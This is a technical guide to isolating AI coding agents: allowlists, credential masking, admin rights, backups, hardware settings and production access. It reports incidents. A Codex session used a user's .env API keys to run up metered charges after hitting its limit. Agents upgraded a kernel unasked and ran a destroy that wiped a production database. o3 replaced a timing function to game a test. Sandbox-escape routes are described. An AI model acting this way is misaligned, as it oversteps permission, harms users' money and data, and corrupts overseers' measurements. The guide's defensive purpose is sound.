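Suppose a stranger wrote the bug report about the checkout page and hid an instruction in it to collect any passwords and send them to a website. The theft requires all three conditions that Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside), so removing any one of them prevents it.

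The developer cannot remove all private data, because the agent has to read the project, which is private. Untrusted text is also hard to avoid, since documentation, error messages and downloaded components all come from strangers. Codex reduces the exposure somewhat by searching a stored copy of the web by default, which makes it harder for an attacker to show the agent a newly planted page, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. Outside communication is usually the easiest of the three to restrict. The shop's code might need to reach only the server that supplies its software packages, and an allowlist can contain just that address.

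An allowlist also helps when there is no attacker. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026), a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes such a case. The user had divided a large job of analysing images and videos among ten Codex sessions, which ran on a ChatGPT subscription with instructions to keep working until they finished. After one session used up its subscription allowance, it wrote programs that sent the remaining work to OpenAI's metered service, which charges for each request. The programs used a key from `.env`, a file in the working folder that held the settings and keys of the user's own application. In one day in July 2026 they made 1,917 requests, for about $453. They also used a Google key from the same file.

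This is one person's account, though it draws on a billing record and a transcript of the session. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that requests of this kind are charged on top of the subscription. The agent had not broken an explicit rule. The user had ruled out the ChatGPT website but had not mentioned the metered service, not having thought that an agent might switch to it.

An allowlist does not require anyone to foresee this. Codex contacts its model from outside the sandbox, so commands inside the sandbox do not need to reach OpenAI's servers. A list that omitted those servers and Google's would have stopped the programs. But the sample list in OpenAI's guide permits `api.openai.com`, the address tested for reachability during the session, so a user who copied the list would have left that route open.

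Codex blocks network access for commands by default. Turning on `network_access` opens the whole internet, and the list of permitted sites takes effect only if the user also turns on `network_proxy`, which is off by default. In Claude Code, the list starts empty and the user has to approve each new site. If prompts are disabled, however, commands can contact sites that are not on the list. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes Claude Code block unlisted sites in every mode.

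An allowlist has several limits that the developer should know about:

- In Claude Code, it does not limit add-ons or the tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules.
- A permitted site may accept uploads from anyone. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain too broad to be safe, since an attacker can have an account there as well.
- The sandbox's proxy, a small program that passes on all permitted traffic, normally goes by the site name that a command gives it and does not look inside encrypted traffic. A hostile program could misstate its destination. Anyone who needs stronger protection has to install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.
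- Most database programs ignore the proxy and fail, even when their server is on the list. The tempting fix is to run them outside the sandbox, where they have neither file nor network limits. On Linux, a test database that the agent starts inside the sandbox works without this exception.

The allowlist is less useful if the developer puts the whole agent in a container. The container must then be able to reach the model's servers, and an allowlist can't be used to separate the agent's own requests from those of a program the agent wrote. The developer therefore has to remove the key from the `.env` file.

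### Credentials

Keeping a key away from the agent altogether is best. After the bill arrived, dev112 disabled the keys in the `.env` file, searched the code for other copies and replaced the keys. A separate working folder without that file would have kept the keys from the agent, provided the agent could not read the original folder.

A provider's spending limit may not stop spending. The user had set a monthly limit of $600 at OpenAI, but that month's charges came to $812.47, with three automatic payments on the day of the incident alone. The user now treats such limits as warnings rather than caps. Using a separate key for each purpose also makes charges easier to trace. The live application used the same Google key as the agent, so the user could not tell how much of the Google bill came from the agent.

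The developer's agent needs very few of her credentials. It can fix the checkout page without her cloud keys or her browser profile, and it can test the page in a new profile with no logins. If she uploads the finished code herself, she can block access to her SSH keys too. She has to name each of these in her settings, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block. Cloud keys are sometimes stored as environment variables, which every program she starts normally receives, so blocking only files doesn't protect them.

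For a task that does need a credential, a proxy can use it on the agent's behalf. Suppose the agent should be able to comment on bug reports on GitHub, which requires a token. In Claude Code, where Anthropic calls this masking, it works as follows:

1. The developer's real token stays outside the sandbox. Commands inside receive a placeholder, which is different in every session.
2. A command puts the placeholder where the token belongs and sends its request to the proxy.
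3. The proxy checks that the destination is on the allowlist, and that this token may go there.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

Nobody can log in with the placeholder, even if the agent prints it, saves it in a file or sends it to an attacker. The proxy has to decrypt each request to replace the placeholder with the real token, and Anthropic still describes the setting that enables this decryption as experimental. If the user forgets to turn it on, GitHub receives the placeholder and refuses the login, but the token stays secret.

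Other configuration mistakes are more serious. Unless the developer lists which sites may receive the token, the proxy will add it to requests for every site on the allowlist. When the secret is part of a longer file, Claude Code uses a search pattern to find it. If nothing matches, Claude Code on Linux leaves the real file readable by default, so blocking the file is safer when the pattern might not match. On a Mac, commands cannot read a masked file at all, so tools that log in with it stop working.

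Claude Code accepts masking rules only from the user's settings, the administrator's settings, and the command that starts it. It ignores rules that come with a project, because a downloaded project could otherwise include one that sends the user's token to the project's author.

Masking prevents theft of the credential but not misuse. If dev112 had masked the OpenAI key and left OpenAI's servers on the allowlist, the proxy would have added the real key to all 1,917 requests and the bill would have been the same. A proxy can prevent this only if it also checks what each request does. According to Anthropic, the proxy in its cloud version of Claude Code checks that an upload goes only to the configured branch of the project before attaching the token. Without such a check, the token itself should have narrow permissions, for example only to comment on a single project.

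OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available to a setup program that installs the project's components, then removes the secrets before the agent starts. This is simpler than a proxy and harder to misconfigure, but it only suits tasks in which the agent never has to log in to anything.

### Administrator rights

Shlegeris's agent could replace the desktop's kernel and edit its boot settings only because it had administrator rights there. A file sandbox on his laptop would have made no difference, since the damaging commands ran on the desktop. Network rules might have blocked the connection, as Claude Code's current sandbox does for the ordinary `ssh` command, but Shlegeris would presumably have approved an exception because logging in to the desktop was the task. If the agent had logged in to an ordinary account there, it could still have completed the task, but its first attempt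 to upgrade the system would have failed.

The developer should therefore run the agent from an account that cannot become administrator without a password, and should not type the password when one of the agent's commands prompts for it. On Linux, the account should also stay out of the docker group, because membership effectively gives it administrator rights. She can install the shop's components inside the project folder without special rights, and do system upgrades herself. As a small safeguard, Claude Code on Linux and macOS refuses to start as administrator when its permission prompts are disabled.

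Setting up a sandbox can be a legitimate reason to use administrator rights. On Windows, Codex's stronger sandbox needs an administrator's approval during installation because it creates restricted accounts and firewall rules, according to OpenAI's *Windows*. The agent's commands then run under those accounts. Refusing approval out of caution would leave the user with a weaker barrier.

### Backups

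Since no sandbox protects the files that an agent has to edit, the project needs a copy somewhere the agent cannot write.

Many ordinary backups fail this test. The July deletions would have erased a copy elsewhere in the home folder along with everything else. A folder that synchronises with an online service may pass the deletion on to the service, and then to the owner's other devices. An unconfined agent can delete files on an external disk that is always plugged in, just as it can in any other folder. The photographs are safest on a disk that the developer unplugs after each backup, or with a service that keeps old versions and requires a separate login to erase them. She should try restoring a few files before she relies on either.

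Git lets the developer undo the agent's mistakes in the code if she saves versions often. OpenAI recommends this, and Codex suggests read-only mode when it starts in a folder without version control. However, Git keeps its history inside the project folder, where the agent could damage it. Codex makes that history read-only, but Claude Code leaves most of it writable so that the agent can save versions. Before giving the agent a large job, the developer should upload a copy of the repository to another computer, using a login the agent does not have.

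None of this would have repaired Shlegeris's desktop quickly, because the machine could not start, though his documents may have been intact. The useful backup against changes to the system itself is an image of the whole disk or a recovery drive that can boot the computer.

### How three products differ

Vendors set different defaults, so the same laptop can be fairly safe with one agent and unprotected with another. The Claude Code entries below are based on Anthropic's October 2026 documentation. The Codex entries are based on OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, which predates the home-folder deletions, so Codex's defaults may have changed since.

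| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes, with no network access for commands | No |
| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands and the programs they start | Shell commands, the programs they start and built-in file editing | All of Gemini CLI, or individual tools such as the shell |
| How a command may leave | A retry outside the sandbox, or a list of excluded commands | Approval by the user or an automatic reviewer, rules for certain commands, or full-access mode | A request for extra permissions, valid for one run |
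| On Windows itself | No sandbox | A sandbox in a stronger and a weaker version | A sandbox that permanently relabels files |
| Desktop control | Takes place on the real desktop, with a prompt for each application | On Windows, sandboxed commands get a private desktop, away from the user's windows | Graphical programs may not work in the sandbox |

Gemini CLI is now mainly a product for organisations. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that Google stopped serving it to free users and to Pro and Ultra subscribers on 18 June 2026. Lyalin and Mullen (2026), in *An important update*, say it remains available with business licences and paid API keys, and direct everyone else to its successor, Antigravity CLI. The successor's sandbox is also off by default, as the settings in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* show, but it asks before running commands and by default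 has no access outside the project.

When a user switches on the sandbox in Gemini CLI on a Mac, the default profile lets the agent write only in the project folder, but it can still read most files and use the network, according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. On the developer's laptop, this would protect her photographs from deletion but leave her SSH keys open to theft. The `strict-proxied` profile restricts both reading and writing and sends network traffic through a proxy. The container option also protects her files better than the default, since the container receives only the project folder unless she adds others.

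#### Leaving the sandbox

All three products provide a way to run commands outside the sandbox, because some legitimate commands fail inside it. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry. If prompts are disabled, however, it runs without approval, and in auto mode a second model reviews it instead of the user. The least obvious exception is that existing permission rules also apply to retries. If the developer once allowed all `curl` commands, which download from or upload to websites, to avoid repeated prompts, that rule also lets them run outside the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false disables these retries.

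She should also be careful with the list of excluded commands. Docker does not work in Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests excluding the specific Docker commands the project needs. An excluded command runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access. If it follows instructions in a project file, as `docker compose` does, the agent can edit the file and then run the command.

Codex can be set never to ask for approval while its sandbox stays on. Commands that need more access then fail, and the agent has to find another way within the limits. This is a good choice for unattended work. Full-access mode, by contrast, removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox. Gemini CLI instead shows which extra folders or network access a command needs. Approval covers only that run, so permission granted for one installation does not last for the rest of the session.

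#### Windows

Anthropic directs Windows users to WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows, where Claude Code can use its Linux sandbox. But WSL2 lets Linux commands start Windows programs, which run on Windows itself, outside the sandbox. A filter blocks this, but only if the user installs it.

Codex has a native Windows sandbox, which OpenAI recommends over WSL2 for most people. The stronger of its two versions runs commands under separate accounts and blocks their network access with a firewall rule. If its setup fails, as it may on a company laptop whose policies forbid new accounts, Codex falls back to the weaker version, which runs commands with a restricted form of the user's own account and has weaker network isolation. Users should check which version they have, because both count as "sandboxed".

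Gemini CLI uses a Windows feature that gives files and programs a level of trust. It marks the files it needs to write as low-trust, and low-trust programs cannot change anything else. The marks stay after the session ends, until someone resets them. OpenAI considered this method for Codex but rejected it because the mark lets every low-trust program on the computer, not just the agent, change the project's files.

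#### Desktop control

Some agents can also operate the screen, clicking and typing in ordinary applications. In Claude Code, this happens on the user's real desktop, outside the sandbox. The applications have the user's full access and may already be logged in to accounts. If the developer approves the browser, the agent can use every site where she is logged in, even though she blocked the browser profile. It is safer to give an agent that operates applications a virtual machine with its own desktop and a new browser profile. A separate account on the same computer provides weaker isolation.

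On a Mac, one program can also control another by sending it messages called Apple Events. Claude Code's sandbox blocks these by default. Some tools need them, but allowing them also lets a sandboxed command start other applications outside the sandbox.

### Fewer prompts and approval fatigue

Vendors promote sandboxes partly as a way to reduce approval fatigue. The user approves a boundary once, and the agent can then run routine commands inside it without asking. OpenAI makes this argument for Codex. When Anthropic introduced its sandboxing feature in October 2025, it reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

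The figure measures convenience. Claude Code's sandbox normally skips the prompt for commands that run inside it, so a large drop is expected, and disabling prompts entirely would reduce them even more. The figure does not show how many harmful actions the old prompts stopped or how many the sandbox has stopped since. Nor does it show that people read the remaining prompts more carefully, which a cure for approval fatigue would have to achieve. It also comes from Anthropic's own staff, who probably understand the prompts better than most users do.

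The remaining prompts matter more than the ones that disappeared, because many are requests to contact a new site or run a command outside the sandbox. Carelessly approving one can undo the rules in this section. Refusing by default is sensible, as is changing the settings when the same legitimate request keeps coming back, so that the developer makes the decision once, when she has time to think.

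Codex and Claude Code can also pass such requests to a second model. OpenAI's reviewer looks for attempts to send out data, search for credentials, weaken security or destroy files, and a request does not go ahead if the review fails or takes too long. A model reviewer isn't subject to fatigue, but it can misjudge a command, and it checks only the requests that would have needed approval anyway. Anthropic does not count its own version as an isolation boundary, and it considers the sandbox around shell commands insufficient for unattended work. If the developer wants to leave the agent running overnight, she should put the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

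## When an AI changes hardware clocks, sensors and firmware settings

An agent with enough access can change how a computer runs as well as what it stores. It can slow the processor, set the wrong date, raise the temperature at which an alarm sounds, or overwrite firmware, the software built into a device. Restoring files from a backup will not undo most of these changes, because the settings are stored on a chip, in a driver or in another device.

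There appears to be no first-hand public record of an agent changing both a sensor's settings and a clock on real hardware. The closest documented cases each match part of that description, and in the two with the best evidence, the owner made the change on the agent's advice.

### Clock speed and clock time

The word "clock" covers two unrelated things. Clock speed is the rate at which a chip works, usually given in megahertz. Lowering it makes the chip slower, cooler and quieter, while raising it makes the chip hotter and eventually unreliable. Clock time is the date and time the computer keeps. Programs use it to check whether certificates have expired, date log entries and start scheduled jobs.

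A wrong system clock can break functions that seem unrelated to it. *System clock is incorrect when cloud agent install script runs*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes cloud machines that started with their clocks about three days behind. Ubuntu's package tool then rejected lists of software updates as "not valid yet" because, by the machine's clock, their validity period had not begun. A clock that is months behind can also make an expired certificate look valid, without any visible error.

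A computer has two clocks. The hardware clock runs on a small battery while the power is off. The system clock, which programs read, is set from the hardware clock at boot, and the computer usually corrects it from a time server. The time zone changes only how the computer displays the time, but it can still cause confusion. According to ArchWiki, a user-written Linux manual, many Linux distributions treat the hardware clock as local time if they detect Windows on the disk during installation. If two operating systems on one computer treat the hardware clock differently, the clock can be wrong by whole hours even if no agent has changed it.

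Well-written programs measure timeouts with a separate counter that only runs forward and that nobody can set, so changing the clock does not affect them. A program that compares dates instead may time out at once, or wait for days, when the date jumps.

An agent can also be wrong about the time on a computer whose clock is right, because the date reaches the model as text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI by planting a false date in a note and giving the agents two tasks that depended on the date, a certificate renewal and a ban on changes to a live system. The false date altered no decision in 30 runs, because an agent with a command line can check the system clock. But when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. An agent without a command line would have nothing to check the tool against.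 The experiments covered only one model, so other models may behave differently.

### Readings, calibration and alarm limits

Reading a sensor changes nothing. ArchWiki gives a command that shows a graphics card's temperature, which the driver labels a "read-only attribute". The risk comes from related settings, which an administrator can often change.

Linux shows many of these settings as small files in a filesystem called sysfs. For a temperature sensor on the motherboard, `temp1_input` contains the reading. Some monitoring chips also have `temp1_offset`, a correction that the chip adds to every reading, and `temp1_max`, the limit that triggers an alarm. An offset of minus 15 degrees makes a part at 85 degrees appear to be at 70 in every program that uses the sensor, including the owner's monitoring software. If the limit is raised instead, the readings stay correct but the alarm comes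 too late or not at all.

The sensor's own firmware can also be changed. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* describes how Chaz Schlarp, a security engineer at Amazon, did this to his own equipment. He gave Claude Opus 5 the firmware of a webcam, a microphone, a monitor, a video capture stick and a small light. The work took 13 hours of the model's time and just under 100 prompts. He was able to disable the webcam's recording light and keep the microphone's mute light on while the microphone was live. Only the small light had any protection against modified firmware, and he found that protection easy to bypass.

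Schlarp asked for these changes, so his experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would make them unprompted. It does show that an owner cannot assume an ordinary peripheral will reject modified firmware, and that an indicator light is weak evidence if its firmware may have been changed.

### Where the settings are and who can change them

The table shows the usual arrangement, though individual devices differ.

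| Place | Typical settings | Who can change them | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics driver tool, such as `nvidia-smi` | Clock speed, power limit, target temperature, memory error correction | Administrator | Most reset, but error correction stays as set |
| Linux sysfs | Processor speed, fan control, sensor offsets, alarm limits | Administrator | Usually reset, unless a startup script applies them again |
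| System date and time | Date, time zone, time server | Administrator | Stay |
| BIOS or UEFI, the firmware that starts the computer | Boot order, memory speed, fan behaviour | Anyone at the keyboard during startup, unless a password prevents it; often an administrator from within the operating system | Stay, even after reinstalling the operating system |
| Server management controller | Power, fans, alarm limits, remote access | Anyone with its login, and often the server's administrator | Stay |
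| Home device | Time zone, schedules, alarm limits | Anyone with the device's login | Stay |

According to NVIDIA's manual for `nvidia-smi`, locking a graphics card's clock speed, changing its power limit and setting its target temperature all require administrator rights. The manual also explains that a new setting for memory error correction, which repairs flipped bits in the card's memory, takes effect only after the next reboot and then persists. If an agent switched error correction off, the card would keep correcting errors until somebody restarted the computer, perhaps weeks later. One option for memory speed similarly takes effect only after the driver restarts. Anyone checking the card therefore has to look at pending settings as well as current ones.

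Blocking the `nvidia-smi` command by name is not enough to stop an AI from changing GPU settings, because other programs, such as a short Python script, can directly use the library behind it. Li and colleagues found the same kind of gap with files, where an agent could use the command line to complete a write that its file tool had blocked. If the agent lacks administrator rights, that limit applies whichever route it uses.

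Server management controllers need particular care because they work underneath the operating system. Each is a small separate computer, with its own network connection, that lets staff restart or repair a server remotely. In Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the security company Eclypsium describes an attack that starts from a network with access to the management controller or to a data processing unit, a chip that helps to run data centres. With access to the data processing unit, an attacker could read and modify the server's memory, and so change an AI model's answers, in under a minute. The attack also required certain protections to be off, and NVIDIA told CNN that strong memory protections can block it. People carried out this demonstration, not an AI agent, but a sandbox on the server would not prevent such an attack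 if an agent could reach these devices over the network.

An AI agent needs no special rights on the computer to change settings on a home device, such as a thermostat's time zone. If the agent can reach the thermostat and knows its password, or can use an app that is already logged in, the thermostat will accept its commands as if they came from the owner.

### Limits that the hardware enforces

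Graphics cards have some built-in protection. In *Nvidia-smi -pl safe throttling limit*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the user mzs1505 asked whether changing the power limit often could damage a card. Someone replied that damage was very unlikely, because the `nvidia-smi` command cannot set a value outside the card's minimum and maximum, and the card slows itself down if it gets too hot or draws too much power. They added that they could not guarantee this, since unforeseen combinations of settings could still cause problems.

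Some chips do not offer the setting. In *GB10 (Asus GX10) GPU maxing out at 60W, firmware/platform cap?*, a user trying to raise a small computer's power quotes Claude Code's finding that every power limit showed as "N/A". If Claude was right that the driver offers no adjustable limit for that chip, even an administrator could not set one with this tool. Whole computers can have limits too. In *DGX Spark stability / out of RAM / overheating*, a reply about a machine that rebooted under heavy load distinguishes a graphics chip slowing itself down from a system hitting "a hard platform limit".

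These limits are meant to protect the chip, and they do much less to protect the work running on it. An agent could choose a permitted power limit that makes a three-hour job take six hours, or switch off error correction and let an error spoil the result of a long calculation. The limits also don't help with firmware changes, because a new firmware image may replace the code that enforced some of them.

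### The nearest documented cases

#### A slowdown that hid a cryptominer

Huntress' *Codex Red* is the best evidence that an agent's advice about clock speed can mislead the person watching a machine. In March 2026, a developer complained to Codex that the fans on a Linux computer were very loud. Codex suggested slowing the processor. The developer ran the command and wrote, "That worked… Silent. Perfect. Resolved."

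The noise came from a cryptominer, a program intruders had installed to earn digital currency with someone else's computer. The miner had been running since the computer started, and it kept running after the slowdown cooled the processor and quieted the fans. Less than two and a half hours later, the developer installed Huntress's monitoring software, which quickly detected malicious activity.

Nobody had changed a sensor. The fans had been a correct, if crude, warning of heavy load, and the new clock speed removed the warning without removing its cause. Huntress had the timestamped chat logs, so the sequence of events is well established. Its overall "C+" for Codex's work is less neutral, because the company sells monitoring by human experts. Working without administrator rights limits both the damage an agent can do and the problems it can diagnose. Codex later helped to remove one miner,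 but Huntress thinks the lack of those rights probably kept it from inspecting several places where the intruders had hidden ways back in.

#### A BIOS image that stopped a computer

The blog Downtown Doug Brown records a firmware change first-hand, with the commands and their output. Its author had a computer from 2008 whose BIOS setup screen froze with 8 gigabytes of memory installed. He gave Claude Code a copy of the BIOS, and about half an hour later it produced a corrected version. He wrote it to the motherboard's chip himself, with administrator rights, and the computer would no longer start.

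Claude found the real bug, a division whose result was too large for the space allotted to it. But its fix shifted several other parts of the BIOS that had to stay in fixed positions. The tool that wrote the file to the chip reported "VERIFIED", which meant only that the chip's contents matched the file, not that the file would work.

To recover, he had to lift one pin of the chip with a soldering iron and attach an external programmer, a device that writes to the chip without using the computer. He then used it to restore the original BIOS from the copy he had kept, which saved the motherboard. Before he tried again, he had Claude test the new version more thoroughly, partly in a simple simulated processor that Claude wrote. That version worked.

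#### Reports of unrequested changes

One user has reported that Claude Code changed the time zone of a home device without being asked. If that account is accurate, this is the closest match for an agent interfering with clock time. Changing the time zone doesn't change the device's underlying time, but it can make the device turn on heating or lock a door at the wrong time if those actions are scheduled by local time.

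In another report, also with little evidence behind it, an agent updated a graphics driver without being asked. This is believable, since Buck Shlegeris's agent upgraded his desktop's kernel when he had asked it only to log in. A new driver can change clock and fan behaviour as a side effect.

Ordinary software can also change hardware settings without warning. Windows Central's *AMD drivers may be overclocking your CPU without asking for permission* describes how loading a settings profile for an AMD graphics card could also raise the speed of the computer's AMD processor. AMD acknowledged an issue in its software. So if a setting changes during an agent's session, the agent may have changed it, but other software could also be the cause.

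#### Changing the timer instead of the speed

In a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, OpenAI's model o3 replaced a software function that measures how long a program takes. No hardware clock changed, but the effect on the owner is similar to that of a miscalibrated sensor, because the measurement no longer matches what it is supposed to measure.

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had an agent speed up 235 small programs for NVIDIA graphics cards, and flagged 14.5% of its submissions as attempts to game the evaluation by one method or another. The agent's goal was a good speed measurement, so it had a reason to interfere with the measurement, unlike an agent fixing a website. An agent told to keep a server's temperature below a limit could have the same incentive if it can also change the sensor's offset.

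### What each barrier would have blocked

None of these isolation measures would have helped the developer with the loud fans or the owner of the old computer, because each personally ran the decisive command outside any sandbox. A person who asks an agent for advice about hardware has to judge the command before running it. In the developer's case, it would have helped to ask which program was keeping the processor busy.

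The table assumes instead that the agent attempts the change itself. It also assumes that nobody has approved an exception for the command.

| Barrier | Processor or graphics card speed | Graphics driver update | Writing the motherboard's BIOS | Home device's time zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account without administrator rights | Blocks | Usually blocks | Blocks | Does not block |
| Process sandbox | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks only if its network rules exclude the device |
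| Ordinary container | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | As above |
| Container with access to a graphics card | Usually blocks | Blocks | Blocks | As above |
| Privileged container | Does not block | Does not block | Does not block | Does not block |
| Virtual machine without physical devices | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks only if its network rules exclude the device |
| Virtual machine with a whole graphics card | Blocks for the processor, not for the card | Protects the host's driver, not its own | Blocks, but leaves the card's own firmware exposed | As above |
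| Separate computer | Does not block on that computer | Does not block on that computer | Does not block on that computer | Blocks only if it is on a different network |

None of these barriers would have stopped o3 from replacing the timing function, because o3 could edit that software. Running the timer where the agent cannot edit it would prevent this. Lin and colleagues run each submission in an isolated process and scan its code for known tricks. They also lock the graphics card's clock speed so that every program runs under the same conditions. An operator who needs a fixed clock speed can lock it from outside the sandbox before the agent starts, so the agent doesn't need permission to change it.

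#### Containers with device access

To give a container a graphics card, an operator shares the driver's device files with it. Programs inside can then run calculations on the card and read its temperature. They normally cannot change its clock speed or power limit, even as the container's administrator, because the driver requires a broad capability that Docker withholds by default. Some performance-measuring tools need that capability too, and an operator who adds it for one of them also gives the agent control of the card's settings. Driver versions may differ, so it is worth testing a harmless change from inside the container, such as setting the power limit to its current value. `nvidia-smi` returns code 4 if the user lacks permission, according to NVIDIA's manual.

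Sharing all of the host's devices to make one of them work is a much bigger mistake. Those devices may include disks, webcams and the hardware clock.

A container and its host use the same system clock. Docker's default settings prevent a container from changing it. If a container in privileged mode sets the date, the date also changes for the host and every other container.

#### Virtual machines with a whole graphics card

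Passthrough gives a virtual machine full control of a physical graphics card. The host gives up the card, and the virtual machine runs its own driver for it. An agent with administrator rights in the virtual machine can then use every option the card supports, including those that change the clock speed, power limit and target temperature. A correctly configured hypervisor keeps the card out of the host's memory, but it does not check whether a power limit is sensible.

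After the session, the main concern is settings that stay on the card. If an agent switches off error correction, deleting the virtual machine does not turn it back on, and the next virtual machine to use the card runs without it. Altered firmware would also carry over.

The operator can reduce this risk in three ways. The first is to run the agent without administrator rights inside the virtual machine, which takes little effort and blocks changes to all of the settings above unless the agent finds a flaw. The second, available on some professional cards, is for the host to keep control of the card and give the virtual machine only a share of it, which normally leaves the clock and power settings with the host. The third is to have the agent submit jobs to a separate machine that has the card, so that the agent never controls the card.

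A virtual machine has its own system clock. An agent that sets the wrong date there will cause trouble with certificates and logs inside the virtual machine, while the host keeps the correct time.

### Protecting the hardware in practice

Suppose a researcher wants an agent to work overnight on an image analysis program, on a Linux workstation with one graphics card. The researcher also has a spare laptop. The following order of steps works for this setup and, with small changes, for a server.

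1. Withhold devices. The researcher gives the agent's container the graphics card, because the job needs it, and nothing else. The webcam and microphone can simply be unplugged. The container gets no administrator capabilities beyond the default, and its network rules exclude home devices and management controllers. If the agent runs as a background service without a container, Linux Audit recommends the setting `ProtectClock`, which restricts a service's access to the clock. A firmware password is worth setting too, though it may protect only the setup screen and not the chip itself.
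2. Record the baseline. After a fresh restart, the researcher saves the full output of `nvidia-smi -q`, which lists the card's settings, and the readings of the other sensors. It helps to record the temperature, clock speed and power draw both at rest and during a typical job. Arch Linux's *timedatectl* is the manual for a command that shows the system clock and its settings, which go into the record as well. For firmware, the researcher notes the version, photographs the setup screens and keeps a copy of the original image. All of this belongs on the laptop, where the agent cannot alter it.
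3. Monitor from the second machine. The laptop collects the card's temperature, clock speed and power draw every few seconds, and keeps its own copy. It should raise an alarm if the readings stop, as well as if they go out of range.
4. Take the time from a trusted source. The workstation synchronises with a time server that the agent cannot administer, preferably over a connection that proves the server's identity. On a closed network, this has to be an internal server. The laptop gets its time separately and compares the two clocks.
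5. Restore after each session. The researcher stops the agent, saves the current settings for comparison, puts back the baseline and restarts the computer. A second comparison after the restart will catch changes that were waiting for it.

The baseline matters because a hardware fault can look just like interference. *DGX Spark (Grace Blackwell GB10) Performance Drop* describes a computer whose graphics chip suddenly would not go above 650 megahertz or 15 watts. Its temperature limit had also dropped to 50 degrees, although the chip was at only 44. Anyone who found this after leaving an agent alone overnight would probably blame the agent, but the user who reported the problem does not mention an agent making any change. The user's continuous record of the chip's behaviour showed when the drop happened. With such a record, the researcher could check which commands the agent was running at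 that moment.

Monitoring from a second machine protects the record, but readings collected by software on the workstation are only as reliable as that software. *ClawGuard* (2026) proposes detecting hijacked agents from the radio emissions of a computer's processor and memory, because an attacker with full control of the operating system can alter system programs and forge or suppress logs. In the Huntress case, the intruders twice tried to stop the monitoring software, and they deleted more than 40 log files, so investigators had to rely on what Huntress had already collected.

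Radio monitoring is excessive for a home workstation. A power meter at the wall socket and a cheap thermometer near the exhaust do the same job less precisely, and no setting on the computer can change their readings. They would have been useful against the cryptominer, because a computer that draws far more power than its baseline while its owner isn't using it is running something, even if its fans are quiet.

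Li and colleagues found that the agents they tested accepted whatever time a tool returned, so a correct system clock is not enough for decisions that depend on the date. They recommend that the harness supply the time through a channel the model cannot override, and that time-dependent checks run outside the model. If the researcher has forbidden uploads before Monday, for example, the upload server should refuse them until Monday by its own clock, because a rule given only in the agent's instructions would depend on the agent getting the date right.

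No single command undoes all the changes to the card's settings. NVIDIA provides separate options to reset the graphics clock and the memory clock. If a restart has not reset the power limit and target temperature, they have to be set back to their recorded values. A change to error correction takes effect only after another restart. NVIDIA also offers a way to reset the whole card, but does not guarantee that it works in all cases, and advises cutting the power if the card is still unhealthy afterwards. A restart from the menu may not cut the power to every component, so switching the machine off completely is safer.

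If the agent could have written firmware, comparing version numbers is not enough, because altered firmware can report the original number. Reading the chip with an external programmer and comparing its code with the saved image is a much stronger check, though the sections that store settings will differ even without tampering. Few people will do this after every session, so it is better to prevent the agent from writing firmware at all. If the task is to change firmware, the researcher should use a spare board and make sure the original image can be restored before writing a new one.

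## Keeping AI systems off production networks

An agent that has permission to change a live service can destroy it without breaking into anything. On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, lost its course website this way, along with a database of two and a half years of students' work. He was using Claude Code to move a second website to the cloud provider AWS, as he explained in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata.

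The agent was running Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers, databases and networks from written descriptions. Terraform records the real resources it manages in a state file. The command `terraform plan` compares the descriptions with the state file and lists the changes needed, and `terraform apply` makes them. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the state file, so it can delete a few test servers or all of a company's infrastructure, depending on which state file is in the folder.

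1. Claude Code advised Grigorev to set up the new website separately. He added it to the course website's Terraform project instead, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the live infrastructure as nonexistent and planned about a hundred new resources, where he expected five or six. The agent began creating them at once because he had turned off its permission prompts, as he recalled in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview.
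3. He stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive with the old state file and pointed the agent to it.
4. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the one for the live website. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the cleanup, and he let it run.

The command deleted the database, servers and network, and AWS deleted the automatic backups along with the database. AWS still had a copy that customers cannot see, and restored it 24 hours later. Grigorev had to buy a better support plan to get quick help, which added about 10% to his AWS bill.

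A sandbox on the laptop would not have prevented this, because the agent's requests went to AWS over an ordinary connection with a valid credential, and any allowlist for this job would have had to include AWS. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, while Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* criticises the wide permissions. Fixing the permissions seems more useful, because people will keep making small setup mistakes and the permissions determine how much damage each one can do.

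### Separate accounts and credentials

The first rule is to give the agent an account and credentials that do not work in production. With a cloud provider, this means using one account for development and another for the live service. Credentials from the development account give no access to the production account unless an administrator there grants it. If Grigorev's agent had been working in a separate account, `terraform destroy` would still have tried to delete the live database after the state files were swapped, but AWS would have denied the request.

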